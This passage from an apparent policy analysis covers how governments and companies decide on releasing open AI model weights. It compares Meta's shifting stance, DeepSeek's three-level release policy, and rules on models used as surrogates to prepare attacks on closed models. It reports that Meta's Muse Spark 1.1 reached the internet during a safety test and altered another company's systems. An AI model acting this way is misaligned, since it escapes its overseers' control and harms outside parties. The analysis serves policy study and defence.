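A decision about releasing weights can cover every copy only if it is made before publication. A government could require a licence before release, as the Commerce Department did for access to Anthropic's models. In the United States this might be unconstitutional, because courts are suspicious of rules that make people ask permission before they publish. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that although it is unclear whether weights count as speech, any licensing scheme should include First Amendment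 protections.

Export controls on open models would require a developer to check the identity of everyone who downloads the weights, which Just Security describes as destroying the core of open access. The controls wouldn't stop Americans from misusing a model at home, and they wouldn't cover a Chinese developer that publishes from China. MacCarthy therefore wants the United States and China to agree on testing, and thinks that access to the American market would give Washington some leverage.

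Without a licence or a treaty, the decision stays with the company.

Meta has changed its policy on releasing weights several times. It restricted access to LLaMA, then released Llama 2 with few restrictions. In July 2024 it published Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best closed models in performance, and Zuckerberg wrote an essay in favour of open release. Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic attack until it had reduced the risk. That summer Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly.

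In July 2026 Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 only as a closed service. MacCarthy reports that the model had reached the internet during a safety test, because an outside tester made a configuration mistake, and had altered another company's systems. In August Meta still planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The closed service can then serve as a kind of staged release, provided Meta runs the same tests on the new version.

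### DeepSeek's conditions

DeepSeek has gone further in defining when it won't publish weights. On 3 December 2026 it put a 12-page summary of its risk policy on its website. The document was gone by the next day, according to the Chinese news article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which gives no reason. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have posted it too early, so it is uncertain whether these rules are in force.

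The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek judges a model separately in each area. The journalist 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the three levels in detail:

| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | Condition for publishing weights |
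|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Ordinary risk assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the frontier models | Analysis against fixed "red lines", protective measures, tests without guardrails, approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier models | No release unless the analysis documents a sufficient safety margin |

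A model might be at L1 for biology and L2 for hacking. Since nobody can publish only the biology part of a model, the stricter level presumably applies to the whole model. At L2, DeepSeek prefers measures that still work after release, which would favour filtering the training data over refusal training.

DeepSeek's policy is more careful than Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing hacking ability beyond the most advanced existing models. DeepSeek asks for extra analysis much earlier, and its red lines, which come from a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, don't move when a competitor publishes something stronger. DeepSeek also says it will record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which addresses, at least on paper, the worry of OpenAI's researchers that a series of small steps could add up.

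The line between L1 and L2 moves as other companies release models. If Moonshot publishes a stronger hacking model, DeepSeek can release one almost as strong under the least strict conditions. The rule is defensible for direct misuse, because criminals could already use Moonshot's model. But each company then relies on the other to have been careful.

A second weakness is that DeepSeek's tests don't show how a model could behave after an attacker fine-tunes it. DeepSeek tests models meant for open release without the filters that surround its own service, which shows how they behave as published. To learn what fine-tuning could do, it would have to train away a model's refusals. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, adds that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is able to deceive from one that is also inclined to. This distinction is sensible for a hosted model, but an attacker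 can change an open model's inclination by fine-tuning.

Outsiders also have to trust DeepSeek's judgement. The ethics committee consists of at least seven people from the company's own teams, who invite outside experts when necessary, and DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin for an L3 release internally. However, it promises a model card with every release that summarises the test results and the reasons for releasing. In December 2024, DeepSeek had joined 16 other Chinese companies in committing to test for severe threats and be open about their models' limits, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The survey by Casper and colleagues later found no mention of data filtering or tampering tests in the documentation for DeepSeek-R1.

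### Surrogates in the rules

None of these rules or policies appears to require a developer to consider whether attackers could use an open model as a surrogate. They concentrate on direct misuse, and a few also affect products built on a model:

| Rule or policy | Direct misuse | Use as a surrogate | Attacks on products built on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary review | No effect if it leaves out open models | Not addressed | No effect if it leaves out open models |
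| Proposed federal bar on Chinese models | Hardly affected | Not addressed | Fewer sensitive systems share a Chinese model's flaws |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks | Not addressed | Little effect |
| EU AI Act, ordinary open model | Little effect | Not addressed | Open developers needn't prepare the usual information for companies that build on the model |
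| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers must assess and reduce the risk | Not addressed by name | Adversarial tests may find flaws before products inherit them |
| DeepSeek's policy | Conditions rise with ability | Not addressed | Model cards may help companies choose |

The thresholds would miss most surrogates anyway. *JailBound* used Qwen2.5-14B to create its attacks on closed models. A model of that size would need about 120 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold, more than 80 times as many as LLaMA-65B was trained on. Similarly, under DeepSeek's levels, a small model that imitates a closed one could be an unusually good surrogate and still be at L1 in every area, because it is less capable than the best open models.

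This omission does limited harm while attackers already have so many surrogates. Lowering the thresholds enough to cover small models would burden thousands of developers and add very little protection. A narrower rule could apply to companies that publish an open model closely related to their own closed one. Before publishing a new Gemma model, for example, Google could check whether attacks prepared on it work better on Gemini than attacks prepared on older open models. If they do, Google could strengthen Gemini before the release.
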